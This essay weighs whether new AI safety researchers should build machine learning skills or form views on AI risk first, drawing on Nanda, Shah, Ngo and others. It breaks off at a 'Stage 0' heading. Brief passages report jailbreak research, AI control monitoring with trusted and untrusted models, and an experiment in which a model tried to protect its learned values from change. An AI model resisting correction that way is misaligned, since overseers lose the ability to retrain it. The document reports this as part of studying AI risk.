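# Research skills or views on AI risk: which should a new AI safety researcher build first?

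## What the disagreement is about

Technical AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including the large-scale catastrophes that some researchers fear from systems far more capable than today's. People entering the field need machine learning research skills, such as programming, running experiments and reading papers. They also need some idea of what could go wrong with AI and which research might prevent it. Experienced people give them conflicting advice about which to develop first.

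A new researcher with a year to prepare full-time has about 2,000 hours. As a rough test for would-be research engineers, DeepMind has suggested being able to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, and a beginner could spend much of the year reaching that level. Time spent reading about alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) comes out of the same 2,000 hours. Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, thinks 500 hours of active reading on the subject would probably do a lot to develop a person's own views, provided the person can enjoy it. But Rogers-Smith thinks this is worse advice for anyone seeking a place on a competitive PhD programme, who needs the time for research experience.

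Newcomers can find organised programmes for both kinds of preparation. Introductory group courses cover the arguments about AI risk and the main lines of research. One of these, the AGI Safety Fundamentals programme, asked for about five hours a week over eight weeks in 2022. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Bootcamps teach machine learning engineering, and in mentored fellowships newcomers work on a project under an established researcher.

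*Skills-first advice* is to learn machine learning and research practice first, and meanwhile to rely on experienced people for the large questions. The argument is that beginners can learn to do experiments now but cannot yet judge how AI will turn out, and that they will absorb the ideas as they work. Ngo (2023) points out in *AGI safety career advice* that deep learning is a shallower field than physicists and mathematicians expect, so first-year university mathematics is enough to start research in it. He also thinks people can pick up many alignment concepts along the way, especially in engineering-heavy jobs.

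*Views-first advice* is to form at least a rough threat model early, meaning a specific account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm, and to use it to choose what to learn and work on. The argument is that people who build skills without asking what those skills are for may become very good at something that does not matter. *How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?*, a page on a question-and-answer site about AI safety, also warns that people without a model of how the risk might play out can put great effort into learning things "off the critical path to good futures", and can even do harm while meaning well.

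Both sides are less extreme than these summaries suggest. Ngo is addressing people who have already decided on alignment research but are not yet machine learning researchers, and he wants all of them to learn the main ideas eventually. The remaining dispute is over which to build first and how much of the year to spend on each. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher (he studies what goes on inside neural networks), suggests in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) spending perhaps 10% of one's time (about five weeks a year) on strategy and high-level thinking over the long run, and more when a career decision is close.

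### Inside views, deference and what one believes in the end

The phrase newcomers hear most often is "form an inside view". An *inside view* is a position that people hold because they can give the argument for it themselves, from ordinary beliefs about the world to the conclusion, with little reliance on trust. This is roughly Nanda's definition, though Nanda admits that the concept is fuzzy. *Deference* is believing or doing something mainly because people one trusts believe or recommend it. There is no sharp line between the two. Someone may start from "intelligence is powerful, and clever people are worried". A year later, the same person may be able to explain how training could give a neural network a goal that its developers never intended, and why such a network might seek power. That explanation is much more detailed, but the person still takes on trust that AGI is coming at all,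 and that it will come from deep learning.

Nobody finishes this process. The slides for the talk *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* call a "true" inside view "ludicrous", because the date of AGI alone depends on economics, computer hardware, international relations and several other subjects. In practice, forming an inside view means breaking one's beliefs into smaller claims and finding out which of them one can defend.

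An *all-things-considered view* is what a person believes after weighing other people's opinions as well as their own reasoning. Suppose a student works through the case for interpretability and finds it weak, while several researchers who have spent years on the question find it strong. Her own reasoning suggests that the work probably will not help, but all things considered, she may think it probably will, because she knows how often beginners miss something. She can honestly state both views, but it helps to keep them separate when she talks to others. If she reports only the second, listeners who also hear from the researchers will count the researchers' opinion twice. Nanda likewise tries hard to form his own views, but defers a good deal to others when making big decisions.

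Forecasters use "inside view" differently from AI safety researchers. In the sense made familiar by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, an outside view starts from a base rate (how often things of this kind happen), while an inside view is a judgement from the particulars of the case. Forecasters are usually advised to trust the outside view more. This causes confusion, because readers of the forecasting literature have learned to be suspicious of inside views and then an AI safety mentor asks them for one.

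The two distinctions also classify some beliefs differently. If a student lists the steps for reproducing a paper and estimates three weeks, a forecaster would call that her inside view. If she then recalls that her last four projects took twice as long as planned and changes her estimate to six weeks, she has taken the outside view. In the AI safety sense, both estimates belong to her inside view, because she deferred to nobody. A commenter made this point in 2017 under an essay on deference by Greg Lewis. Another commenter suggested three levels instead of two: a person's model of the problem, that model corrected for base rates and the person's own likely errors, and the belief the person reaches after also hearing from peers. From here on, "inside view" has only the AI safety sense.

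### Three things that "having views" can mean

An adviser who tells a newcomer to have views, or not to bother with them yet, may have any of several questions in mind.

One question is whether AI is a grave risk at all. The slides on inside views break a typical answer into four claims: that AGI will more likely than not arrive within 50 years, that it will by default want things that lead to catastrophe, that if so it will probably get them, and that people can do something today to make this less likely. Each claim raises further questions. Nanda compares forming a view here to doing a PhD, which takes several years to give someone an inside view of one narrow area, and he thinks whether AGI threatens humanity's existence is a much harder question than most thesis topics.

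Another question is which threat model and which research agenda deserve work. A *research agenda* is a connected programme of research problems whose solution its authors think would reduce AI risk, and its *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which the work should do so. Someone may be quite sure that AI is dangerous and still not know whether the main danger is systems with the wrong goals or companies and governments that fail to coordinate. They may also not know how to choose between, say, interpretability and training models on human feedback. According to Rogers-Smith, much of the disagreement among researchers is over which strategies would work, and most of them think that most alignment research other than their own is somewhere between useless and harmful.

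The last is how to make progress within one specialty. This takes *research taste*, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Nanda notes that people sometimes also call this an inside view, although pure mathematicians need it just as much and it need not involve risk. He thinks a person can do good research in some areas of AI safety without making a catastrophe any less likely.

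Much of the dispute comes from confusing these questions. The skills-first case is strongest on the first, which is too hard for a beginner to settle in a year, and on the last, since people acquire taste by doing research with someone who has it. The views-first case is strongest on the choice of agenda, where a mistake can waste years. A mentor who says "develop your own inside view of interpretability" may only mean that the student should learn to predict which experiments will work. The student may hear that she must first prove that AI is dangerous and then find the single best agenda. Nanda misread the same advice in a similar way.

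The three questions also differ in how safely one can defer on them. Nanda suggests asking of any expert, "would they know if they were wrong?" An experimenter with poor taste finds out within weeks or months, because the experiments fail, but someone with a mistaken picture of how AI could cause a catastrophe may not find out for decades. By that test, skills-first advisers ask newcomers to defer on the questions where experts get the least corrective feedback. This is a weakness in their position, but it does not show that beginners would do better alone, since they get no more feedback on these questions than experts do.

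### Leading research and carrying it out

The right order may also depend on the job. Rohin Shah's *FAQ: Advice for AI alignment researchers* (2021) divides the field's technical jobs into research leads, who propose and run projects, and research helpers, who carry out projects that other people have proposed. Rogers-Smith calls the helpers contributors. The roles overlap, since leads need some skill in execution and contributors need some judgement about what to try next.

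Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide lists what each role requires, and almost all of the list is copied from Shah. In empirical work, which means running experiments on existing models, a lead needs strong research taste, strong knowledge of alignment and moderate programming. A contributor needs strong programming, with moderate taste and knowledge of alignment. Leads in theoretical work need the best judgement of all, because they get so little feedback from reality. Theoretical contributor roles hardly existed, and in May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of them only at the Alignment Research Center. Most leads have PhDs, but by the guide's count at least ten people without one were clearly worth funding as leads in April 2022.

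Rogers-Smith concludes from this that the more control people have over the direction of their work, the more they should invest in views of their own, which softens the dispute somewhat. At the time, DeepMind was happy to talk to contributors who could explain little more than instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek things like resources. But such a contributor has to trust DeepMind to pick valuable research, and could not lead any.

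Some people think even engineers should start by giving risk some thought, though their job seems to need it least. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* first advises readers to work out which issues they care about, on the grounds that hiring managers have no interest in an engineer, however good, who cares about none. Caring about an issue is less demanding than being able to argue for it.

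The division by role also does not settle what to do in the first year, because many newcomers do not yet know which role will suit them. Rogers-Smith treats the early steps towards both empirical roles as much the same (basic deep learning, some implementation, some research experience) and holds that nobody needs strong views at that stage. They need them later, around the time they choose what to study for a PhD.

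The guide quotes a complaint from Shah that fits that timetable. He describes people who enter an area, look at what others are doing, and spend a few minutes or perhaps hours thinking about why. He doesn't object to starting this way, and says he did so himself. He worries that they then carry on for years without looking for flaws in the argument that connects their work to a better outcome, which he expects to make much of it "orders of magnitude less useful than it could be". This is his impression from looking at other people's work, and he offers no measurement. He is objecting to people who never stop deferring, so his complaint still allows a beginner to defer for a while.

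### Where the instruction came from

The advice to form an inside view comes largely from two overlapping communities that supplied many of AI safety's early researchers. Rationalists gathered around blogs and forums such as Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to study how to reason well. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Nanda describes a general feeling among rationalists that inside views are good and deferring is bad. The question-and-answer page calls forming an inside view "the standard advice" for aspiring researchers, and for policymakers and grantmakers too. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* extends the advice to people bound for policy work or community-building, but puts practice before views, describing a few first steps in alignment research as a great way to start forming an inside view.

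The main text on the other side is *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) by Greg Lewis, who was then working on catastrophic biological risks. Lewis argued that in nearly all cases people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally well-placed person. They should believe the relevant experts where those experts agree, and have little confidence in any answer where they are divided. He thought that both communities were far too immodest and did not practise what they preached, since members who readily disagreed with outside experts tended to defer to a few admired figures of their own.

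Lewis still wanted people to think for themselves, because nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. He recommended keeping two sets of beliefs, so that a researcher can build her own model and argue for it in public while privately expecting that the consensus is right. This suits a working researcher well, but it gives less help to a newcomer choosing an agenda. The researchers she would consult are divided, and under Lewis's rule for divided experts she should be unsure, which doesn't settle what she should work on.

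Three years later, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris looked for a middle position in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020). He described one bad culture in which people are embarrassed to say that an argument has not persuaded them, and another in which they feel like fools for believing anything on trust. He would let people act on arguments they have not fully checked, as long as they know which steps they are taking on faith, much as a mathematician knows the gaps in a proof sketch. But he wanted researchers to ask whether their work is valuable and to try to understand the whole argument for how it leads to a good outcome. He thought operations staff should be able to do their jobs without feeling insecure about knowing less.

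Ngo replied under the post that it was odd to discuss only deference to other effective altruists, because a community's own experts may disagree with experts at large. The two groups did disagree about AI. Nanda wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of the world thought AI safety was nonsense, and a newcomer who deferred to that majority would never have entered the field. Skills-first advisers who send beginners to "experienced people" usually mean people already in the field, most of whom are there because they found the arguments convincing.

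## The reasoning behind each order

A newcomer who defers to experienced people still needs usable advice from them, and they usually give it in a sentence or two. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, argued in an August 2022 comment on Nanda's *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* (2022) that this is too little for anyone who wants to do independent research.

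### Alice, Bob and "robustness"

Nanda began his post by claiming that people overrate inside views. He wrote that the obvious reason to form one is to have truer beliefs, but that most people would get those by copying a few good researchers. Shah answered that inside views have a different purpose. Researchers are trying to add to human knowledge, and he thinks they need a detailed model of their subject to do that, whether or not their conclusions are more accurate than other people's.

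In his example, Alice is an expert in alignment, and Bob, who wants to enter the field, trusts her judgement. He asks her what would be most valuable to work on. Alice has a detailed picture of how alignment could fail and a sketch of some solutions, and one cluster of solutions looks best to her. She has to squeeze all of this into a phrase, so she says "probably robustness of neural networks". (A robust network keeps behaving well when its inputs are unusual, or when someone is trying to fool it.)

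Suppose Bob starts a project on robustness the next day. He might teach an image classifier to cope with blurred photographs, whereas Alice was thinking about systems that pursue the wrong goal in situations unlike their training. Shah expects that Bob will improve robustness in some way Alice did not mean, and that the improvement will be useless for alignment, because her judgement rested on constraints Bob has never heard of.

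Shah thinks Bob should first think about how solving robustness would reduce the risk from AI, and start a project only when he has an answer that satisfies him. Alice's advice still matters because it tells him what to think about, but he may end up disagreeing with her and preferring impact regularisation, which means training AI systems to avoid large side effects. Shah says that if Bob had to bet on which of them was right, he should bet on Alice, who has more experience. But Bob has to decide where to spend his time. Without Alice's model, he has perhaps a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness, compared with perhaps 50% on impact regularisation, which he understands. Progress on robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to make up the difference, and Shah thinks it probably isn't.

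Bob can think Alice is probably right about which topic matters and still do better by working on the other one. Suppose that only one of the two topics matters, that progress on it is worth the same whichever it is, and that Bob is 90% sure Alice is right to pick robustness. Suppose also that he has a 1% chance of making progress on robustness and a 50% chance on impact regularisation. His chance of doing something valuable is then 0.9% if he works on robustness (0.9 × 0.01) and 5% if he works on impact regularisation (0.1 × 0.5). He would need to be more than 98% sure that Alice is right for robustness to be the better choice.

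These results depend heavily on the 1%, which is Shah's guess. If Bob's chance on robustness were 10%, the topic would need to be only five times as valuable. His chance depends on how much of Alice's model he learns, and he would learn far more of it from regular conversations and criticism of his plans than from one phrase. Shah adds that if Alice is around to mentor Bob, he could carry out her research agenda, which would probably have more direct impact than either other option.

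The 50% figure also depends on Bob already being able to do research. Someone who has never trained a model has a poor chance on any topic, however well he understands why it matters. So the example makes a strong case against choosing your own project based on someone else's short answer, but it is weaker evidence on whether a complete beginner should spend next month on threat models or on programming.

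Shah does not think everyone needs a broad inside view. He knows of people without one who work on projects under better-informed mentors, although he could not immediately think of anyone without one who was doing great independent safety research. He also called it "a pretty reasonable strategy" to choose an area by deferring to others and then build an inside view of that area alone. Nanda agreed with most of Shah's comment. He conceded that he had understated the importance of inside views for people who want to lead alignment research, but thought these people could form such views on the job or during a PhD, while doing research under a mentor.

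### Nanda's four reasons

Nanda had already gone through the reasons for forming inside views in his essay about his own, and he gives them very different weights.

He finds truth the least convincing of the reasons. He thinks it is easy to find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a question for longer, and to believe what they believe. For instance, he is happy to defer to Greg Lewis on biosecurity. In the later post he proposed two crude rules for questions about alignment: list the five researchers one rates most highly and go with the majority, or pick one of the five at random and believe everything that person believes. He admitted that neither rule is great but predicted that they would beat the vast majority of inside views, because an inside view feels true to the person who holds it, and many people hold inside views that contradict each other.

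A majority vote improves on a single expert only to the extent that the experts make different mistakes. Take five people who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is right only 70% of the time. Richard Ngo raised this problem in 2020, in a reply to Buck Shlegeris, who had written that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been around. Ngo said this claim fails on any question where the whole community is wrong. If AI risk is not a big deal, people who have spent longer in the community will have worse opinions about it. David Manheim added that when errors are correlated, outside sources are worth seeking even if they are slightly less accurate on average. The same limit applies to Nanda's five researchers, who all work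 on alignment.

Nanda accepts the health of the community as a reason to form one's own views, though he would give it at most 5% of his effort. He worries about information cascades. One person works on a problem because a colleague thinks it matters, a third joins after seeing two believers, and a fourth joins after seeing three, although only the original colleague examined the argument. People who think for themselves may also notice holes that better researchers have missed.

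The two remaining reasons are motivation and research quality. Nanda finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, though he says this is a fact about his own psychology and won't be true of everyone. The research quality reason is close to Shah's point. Researchers make many small decisions every day, and they make them better when they understand what is going on and why the work matters. Nanda ranks motivation first for himself, then research quality and "impact" equally, with community health far behind. He doesn't explain "impact" there, but he may mean the reason about having true beliefs, which he introduces by saying that having an impact is hard.

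The two reasons he cares about most, motivation and research quality, affect a beginner differently. Someone who cannot study for a year without knowing what it is for should look at the arguments early, even if she forms mediocre views, because otherwise she may not finish the year. Research quality is less urgent because she doesn't need a good picture of a specialty until she is making decisions in it, and she can hardly get one before she has a specialty.

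### Ten researchers who disagree

Nanda gives a toy example about research quality in which the world has ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things, and a newcomer cannot tell who is right. All things considered, she should give each of them 10% credence. But Nanda thinks she will get much more research done if she picks one at random, fully adopts their views and dives into their agenda. Even if only one of the ten is right, he expects this to be much better on average than working from a mixture of all ten.

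This is true only if doubling the time spent on an agenda more than doubles the results. Suppose a year of undivided work is worth 1 on the right agenda and nothing on the other nine. A newcomer who picks one at random has a one in ten chance of being right, so her year is worth 0.1 on average. If she divides the year equally among all ten, she is certain to spend a tenth of it on the right one. If results grow in proportion to time, that is also worth 0.1, and she gains nothing by specialising.

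Suppose that each agenda takes three months to learn before a newcomer can contribute anything. A newcomer who divides her year among the agendas spends only about five weeks on each and produces nothing. One who picks a single agenda at random has a 10% chance of nine productive months on the right one, which is worth 0.075. Dividing the year would be better if the early weeks were the most productive. If a tenth of the year were enough to get a third of the results, dividing it would be worth about 0.33, more than three times as much as picking. Research is probably closer to the case with the three-month delay, because people have to learn an area's methods and earlier results before they can add to them.

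Nanda also simplifies by treating nine of the agendas as worthless. Someone who spends a year on a mistaken agenda learns methods she can use elsewhere, so the year isn't entirely wasted. The newcomer also has to remember that she picked at random, because after two years among people who share the agenda, she may well think the evidence led her to it. Nanda's habit of keeping his own view separate from his all-things-considered view is some protection against this.

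The example looks better for the field as a whole. If each newcomer adopts one agenda and together they cover all ten, some will work on the right one even if nobody knows which it is. Nanda thinks basically every safety researcher with an idea for an agenda should get funding, including those whose agendas he considers worthless, and that each agenda should have enough people to carry it out well. He thinks a good way to bring this about is for people to choose the agenda that suits them best and defer on everything else.

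The example doesn't really conflict with the story of Alice and Bob. Bob fails because he takes a phrase from Alice without the model behind it, while Nanda's newcomer succeeds because she adopts a whole model, which would be hard to do from a conversation or two. Nanda thinks a research mentor's main job is to lend students a conceptual framework. Students slowly absorb it by having their decisions corrected, and later extend it with their own ideas. He says ready access to his own mentor, Chris Olah, made him a much more effective interpretability researcher.

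### Marking the steps one takes on trust

Shlegeris's compromise between checking everything and trusting everything starts from a mistake of his own. What first convinced him that technical safety research was useful was roughly this: superintelligence would be a big deal, nobody knows how to pick a good goal for one, so it may be valuable to find out. Looking back, he saw that the argument relied on several assumptions he had not noticed:

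- AI systems might gain power gradually, so that the world meets systems as capable as dozens of people long before it meets one as capable as all of humanity, which makes it less clear that superintelligence leads to extinction.
- Some other upheaval, such as nanotechnology or a totalitarian government with powerful new tools, might come before superintelligence.
- Useful safety work might be very hard to do before anyone knows what technology AGI will use.

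He thinks there are pretty good answers to all of these, and the argument still convinced him ten years later. But he regrets mistaking it for a complete argument when it was the equivalent of a proof sketch, which roughly explains why something should be true but leaves out the details.

Shlegeris borrows a remedy from proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. In one of them, Lean, a user can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet, and the program accepts it for now and checks the rest. A difficult proof may begin as a single "sorry". The user breaks it into smaller steps, each with its own "sorry", and replaces these with real proofs over time. Shlegeris wants people to treat the case for their work the same way. They can go on believing a step because the philosopher Nick Bostrom believes it, but they should write that down so they know what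 kind of news ought to change their minds.

In an invented example, a newcomer drawn to interpretability might write such a map in four steps. First, AI systems will become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which she takes on trust from people in the field. Second, such a system could have goals that its developers did not intend and could hide them, and she can give the argument for this herself. Third, researchers who look inside the network could find such goals, but the few papers she has read on this cover small cases. Fourth, the developers would act on what the researchers found, which she had not thought about until she wrote it down. The map might take her an evening, and she would then know what specifically to look up and how much she is taking on trust.

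Shlegeris says people who don't keep track of this repeat an argument where it isn't relevant, or fail to notice when an objection ought to change their minds. He once asked a safety researcher how a project, if it went as well as possible, would make powerful AI systems easier to align, and the researcher had not really thought about it.

Shlegeris himself says the comparison with proofs has limits. For real-life questions, he often prefers to weigh many separate arguments instead of relying on one long chain, so that if one argument fails, his overall belief shifts only a little. Shah raised another difficulty with Nanda's similar exercise, which repeatedly splits a large claim into smaller ones. He agrees that the number of levels a person can reach before having to defer is a good measure of their inside view. He is less sure that the exercise is a good way to build one, because the hard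 part is finding the right way to split the claim. A beginner's top two levels will be bad and will change over time. Even Shah and Shlegeris split the case for working on AI safety differently.

A map like this takes little work, so a newcomer can draw one in her first week whichever order she chooses. She will have to redraw it later, but she won't have wasted much effort if the first version was poor.

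### A year's preparation in invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice of order depends on. In it, the value of a year's preparation equals the months of usable skill it produces multiplied by the chance that the person then works in a useful direction.

Under Plan A, skills-first, the newcomer spends all 12 months on general machine learning skills, then defers to others about what to work on. The direction she takes from them has a 0.30 chance of being useful. Some of what she learned will not help in that direction, so only a share *s* of the 12 months counts. Under Plan B, views-first, she spends 3 months on threat models and 9 on skills that match the direction she has chosen. All 9 months count, and her chosen direction has a chance *q* of being useful.

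- Value of Plan A = 12 × *s* × 0.30
- Value of Plan B = 9 × *q*

The plans are equally good when *q* is 0.4 × *s*. If 90% of her general skills carry over, Plan A is worth 3.24 and Plan B breaks even at a chance of 0.36. Her three months of reading and thinking then have to give her a 36% chance of choosing well, compared with 30% for the experts she would otherwise have trusted, which is a lot to expect of a beginner. If only half carry over, Plan A is worth 1.8 and Plan B breaks even at 0.20. Plan B can then be better even if she chooses noticeably worse than the experts would have, because she avoids spending six months learning things she will never use. At *s* = 0.75, the plans tie if her choice is exactly as good as theirs.

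So the better order depends a good deal on how general the early skills are. Rogers-Smith thinks the first steps towards both empirical roles are much the same, which implies a high *s*, at least for someone who is sure of doing empirical work. A newcomer who might end up in theory, or outside technical research altogether, should assume a lower *s*.

The quality of the advice matters even more. Using Shah's 1% for a newcomer who has only a phrase to go on, and an invented 0.45 for one who works with a good mentor every week, gives these results:

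| Whose judgement Plan A relies on | Share of skills that carries over | Chance the direction is useful | Value of Plan A | Chance at which Plan B breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General opinion in the field | 0.9 | 0.30 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| General opinion in the field | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| One phrase from an expert | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A good mentor, every week | 0.9 | 0.45 | 4.86 | 0.54 |

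A beginner who works on threat models alone would have to be right more than half the time to catch up with one who builds skills under a good mentor. If the beginner building skills has only a phrase to guide her, almost any view of her own would be better than none. A mentor would also help someone on Plan B. If talking with one cut her time on threat models from three months to one, she would have 11 months left to build matching skills and would break even if she were right 44% of the time.

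A newcomer on Plan A cannot count on finding a mentor, though. If she has a one-in-five chance of finding one and otherwise relies on general opinion, her average chance of a useful direction is 0.33, and Plan B breaks even at about 0.40. Skills-first advisers can fairly reply that the skills she builds under Plan A improve her odds of getting a mentor, which is the case in the bottom row.

The calculation also treats each month of skill as equally valuable, while Nanda's ten researchers assume that each month is worth more as skill deepens. If value grows with the square of the number of usable months, Plan B breaks even at 0.43 when 90% of the skills carry over, and at 0.13 when half do. Squaring strengthens the case for whichever plan leaves her with more usable months.

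A newcomer without a mentor can get some of the benefit by asking questions. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah suggested that outsiders who want an AI company to use their research should describe their plan to someone who works there before putting much time into it. He thinks this is probably the best thing they can do to get their work used, and that surprisingly many people skip it. His example is research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent. Outsiders pointed to successful jailbreaks as evidence that companies were bad at aligning their models. According to Shah, the team at DeepMind had not tried to stop them, because it did not think the models of the time were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry. Models have since become more capable, and he says his team would now definitely use research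 on defending against jailbreaks.

This real case is close to the story of Alice and Bob, but it shows a weakness in the calculation. The chance that a direction is useful changes over time. A newcomer who had asked DeepMind in the earlier period might have dropped a topic that the company would want a year or two later. Shah was also talking only about research a company could use almost immediately, and he agreed that research can be worthwhile for other reasons.

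### Whether practice has to come first

Beginners may form poor views if they haven't done any research. Nanda thinks inside views develop naturally, and much better, while people are trying to contribute. He advises people to try things, such as spending ten hours on a research idea, writing it up and listening to the criticism.

This objection suggests a Plan C, with nine months of general skills followed by three months on threat models. Compared with Plan B, the newcomer loses some skills that don't match the direction she later chooses, but she forms her views with more experience. Plan C is better if those views are more than 1/*s* times as likely to point in a useful direction, where *s* is the share of skills that carry over. They need to be only about 11% more likely to do so if 90% of skills carry over, but twice as likely if half do.

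Shah and Nanda disagree about how much practice improves such views. Shah accepts that people form an inside view of the topic they work on. Someone who trains models on human feedback, for example, will learn what goes wrong with human feedback. But he does not think this gives them an overall view of AI risk and what to do about it, and he says he formed his own mostly by reading and thinking. On his account, nine months of machine learning would do little to help the newcomer on Plan C with the broad question, so she might as well have taken up that question at the start.

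Whether research skills help someone judge a claim about AI risk probably depends on the claim. Experience training models helps a person judge whether training could give a network a goal that nobody intended, but teaches them little about whether governments would cooperate in a crisis. Ngo made a related point in reply to Shlegeris, arguing that as the effective altruism community becomes more professional, people need more background and technical knowledge before they can usefully join its debates. That favours building some skills first, and the need has presumably grown since 2020.

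On the other hand, people get better at reasoning about these questions by doing it. Shlegeris worries that people who only defer never practise thinking for themselves, the skill that makes experienced people's opinions valuable. They may not learn the arguments that the experts find persuasive. Nanda calls trying to think for oneself great training, however good or bad the conclusions are. A newcomer who puts off all such thinking for a year therefore starts late on a skill she will need.

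### Skills that lock people in

Views-first advisers also worry that people choose a research direction because they are already good at it. A newcomer learns a set of tools because they are popular or enjoyable. A year later she is good at them and has friends and perhaps a publication in the area, so when she finally asks which work matters most, she concludes that it is the work she already does.

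This can happen even if she is unbiased. Suppose that after 12 months in one specialty, 90% of her skills are usable there and half are usable in another direction. Her specialty has a 0.30 chance of being useful, so staying gives her 10.8 × 0.30 = 3.24 expected useful months, as before. She has 6 usable months in the other direction, so its chance would have to exceed 0.54 for switching to be better. She could correctly believe that the other direction is 1.5 times as likely to be useful, at 0.45, and still be right to stay. If she had compared the two before she started, she would have chosen the other direction.

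Nanda's opinion of his own field fits this worry. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, he thinks interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research. Lock-in could be part of the reason, though a field can also attract too many people because it is interesting. But Nanda's case counts somewhat against the objection, since he still holds this opinion after years in the field.

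Plan B has the same problem and may make it worse. A newcomer who spends nine months on skills that match one threat model has narrower skills than someone who learned general machine learning, and fewer of them will carry over if the threat model turns out to be wrong. She has also argued for the threat model, perhaps in public, which makes it harder to drop. General skills protect against a bad choice, as long as they really are general and the person stops at some point to choose.

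Which skills are generally useful also changes over time. In December 2025, Shah said that over the previous year or two his team had needed more people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it" rather than look for the ideal approach and write a paper about it. The team had plenty of ideas, and the hard part was building them into Gemini, Google's main AI model, without damaging something else. He said this meant more software engineering relative to machine learning research, though he still cares about research taste and conceptual ability. Someone who wants that kind of job has a good reason to put engineering first and let other people choose the direction.

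Shah, however, named Redwood Research's work on AI control as the outside research that had been most useful to his team. AI control means arranging safeguards around a model so that it cannot do much harm even if it is trying to. Shah said that DeepMind had always planned to monitor its systems, and that Redwood's work gave it a way to think about testing that monitoring, including a distinction between trusted and untrusted models. The Redwood researchers had a developed view of the problem, but they were also experienced. Their example is a reason to have views by the time one leads research and does not show that a beginner should start with them.

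### A view that no experiment can check yet

Nobody gets quick feedback on the large questions because, as Shah says, "you can't just run experiments on AGI". He concludes that people have to get better at answering the overall question by thinking about it. A sceptic could as easily conclude that three months of thinking will make a beginner more confident but no more accurate, since she has no feedback to correct her.

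Experiments on present systems help answer parts of the question, but people disagree about how much they show. According to Wiblin's summary of the December 2025 interview, Shah looked into the examples of models lying and scheming and thought most did not resemble what people fear, which is a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal that its makers did not intend. In one Anthropic experiment, a model tried to protect the values it had learned in training from being changed, and Shah thought this was arguably what its training had taught it to do. He thinks a catastrophe from an AI with unintended goals is plausible enough to work on, but finds no argument strong enough to make him expect one by default. Most people working on AI safety have seen the same experiments, yet according to the summary they do expect such a catastrophe unless there is a massive effort to prevent it.

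The plans for keeping much more capable systems under control are in a similar position. In an interview Reed recorded in June 2026, a guest whose new nonprofit, Resolution, is pursuing neglected research ideas said that the leading companies have broadly similar plans, which could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a crucial "phase shift" once models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right about the shift, success with today's models is weak evidence about what will happen after it.

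Nanda seems to have become more relaxed about such questions. In 2022 his standard question to researchers was why, concretely, their direction reduced the risk from AI. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that safety people love asking how, concretely, something will lead to good outcomes, and that predicting the future is pretty hard. He said nobody should expect a precise answer, but he did not call the question pointless.

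This limits what a newcomer can do with the calculation above. After her year she won't be able to tell whether the chance that she chose well was 0.20 or 0.36, and neither will her advisers. She can find out more about the other quantities. She can learn which skills several directions share from job descriptions and people who do the work, and she will usually know whether she has a mentor who explains the reasons behind the advice or only a phrase to go on.

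## What published career guides tell newcomers to do

A newcomer who wants to know which skills several directions share will probably start with a career guide. People in AI safety have written many, and most list things to learn, often with a rough timetable. The timetables differ less than one would expect from the two arguments about order, and nearly all include much less reading about AI risk than the three months in Plan B.

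### Guides that start with practice

Ngo puts finding a mentor ahead of everything else. In *AGI safety career advice* he calls alignment "mentorship-constrained", meaning that the field has too few people who can train the beginners it attracts. He tells anyone with little research experience to look for the best mentor they can find, perhaps in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company. That mentor may work outside alignment, as most of the best ones do. But because a PhD takes so long, he wants a PhD supervisor to be keen on at least some work relevant to alignment.

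He then tells newcomers to work directly with neural networks, even if they prefer theory. Many junior researchers he meets want to do "conceptual research". He advises them to assume that such work is useless until somebody turns it into code or proofs, and that they will have to do this themselves. Senior researchers may be able to step back and think mainly about high-level solutions, because they have intuitions from experiments. Ngo thinks threat modelling can be useful without code, but he finds most of it too vague to help anyone.

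In Ngo's own training plan, the newcomer works through Nanda's introduction to interpretability, replicates published papers, and then tries to extend their results. Ngo doesn't say how long this should take.

Ngo leaves the large questions until later partly by answering them for the reader. He assumes she already sees AGI safety as the best way to have a big impact. The three kinds of alignment research he finds most promising are scalable oversight (using powerful models to help judge what other models produce), mechanistic interpretability and alignment theory. He also names several lines of work that he thinks newcomers overrate. A reader who follows this advice borrows her view of research agendas from Ngo. He asks her to think for herself about smaller things. Since most research directions fail, he wants her to look hard for the basic reason hers would succeed.

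Nanda's advice on entering mechanistic interpretability, last updated in September 2025, gives the most specific timetable. He recommends spending at most one month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. In that time, the newcomer writes a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) and learns a handful of standard techniques well enough to code them. He particularly warns academics against spending months reading papers before they write any code.

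She then spends two to four weeks on throwaway practice projects of one to five days each, which needn't be important or new. If she has learned nothing after two hours, she should try another approach. At the end of each project, she should spend at least an hour working out what went wrong. After that she moves to sprints of one or two weeks, and drops the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks really promising. Someone working full-time would therefore start choosing projects with some care after about two months.

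Nanda recommends this order because people quickly learn to run experiments and read the results, since they soon find out whether they got it right. Research taste takes much longer to develop. He tells beginners to ignore it for now and to "cheat" when they need it, by taking a problem from a mentor or making a small extension to a published paper. He also warns that novices often become confident in their ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones.

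### "Stage 0"

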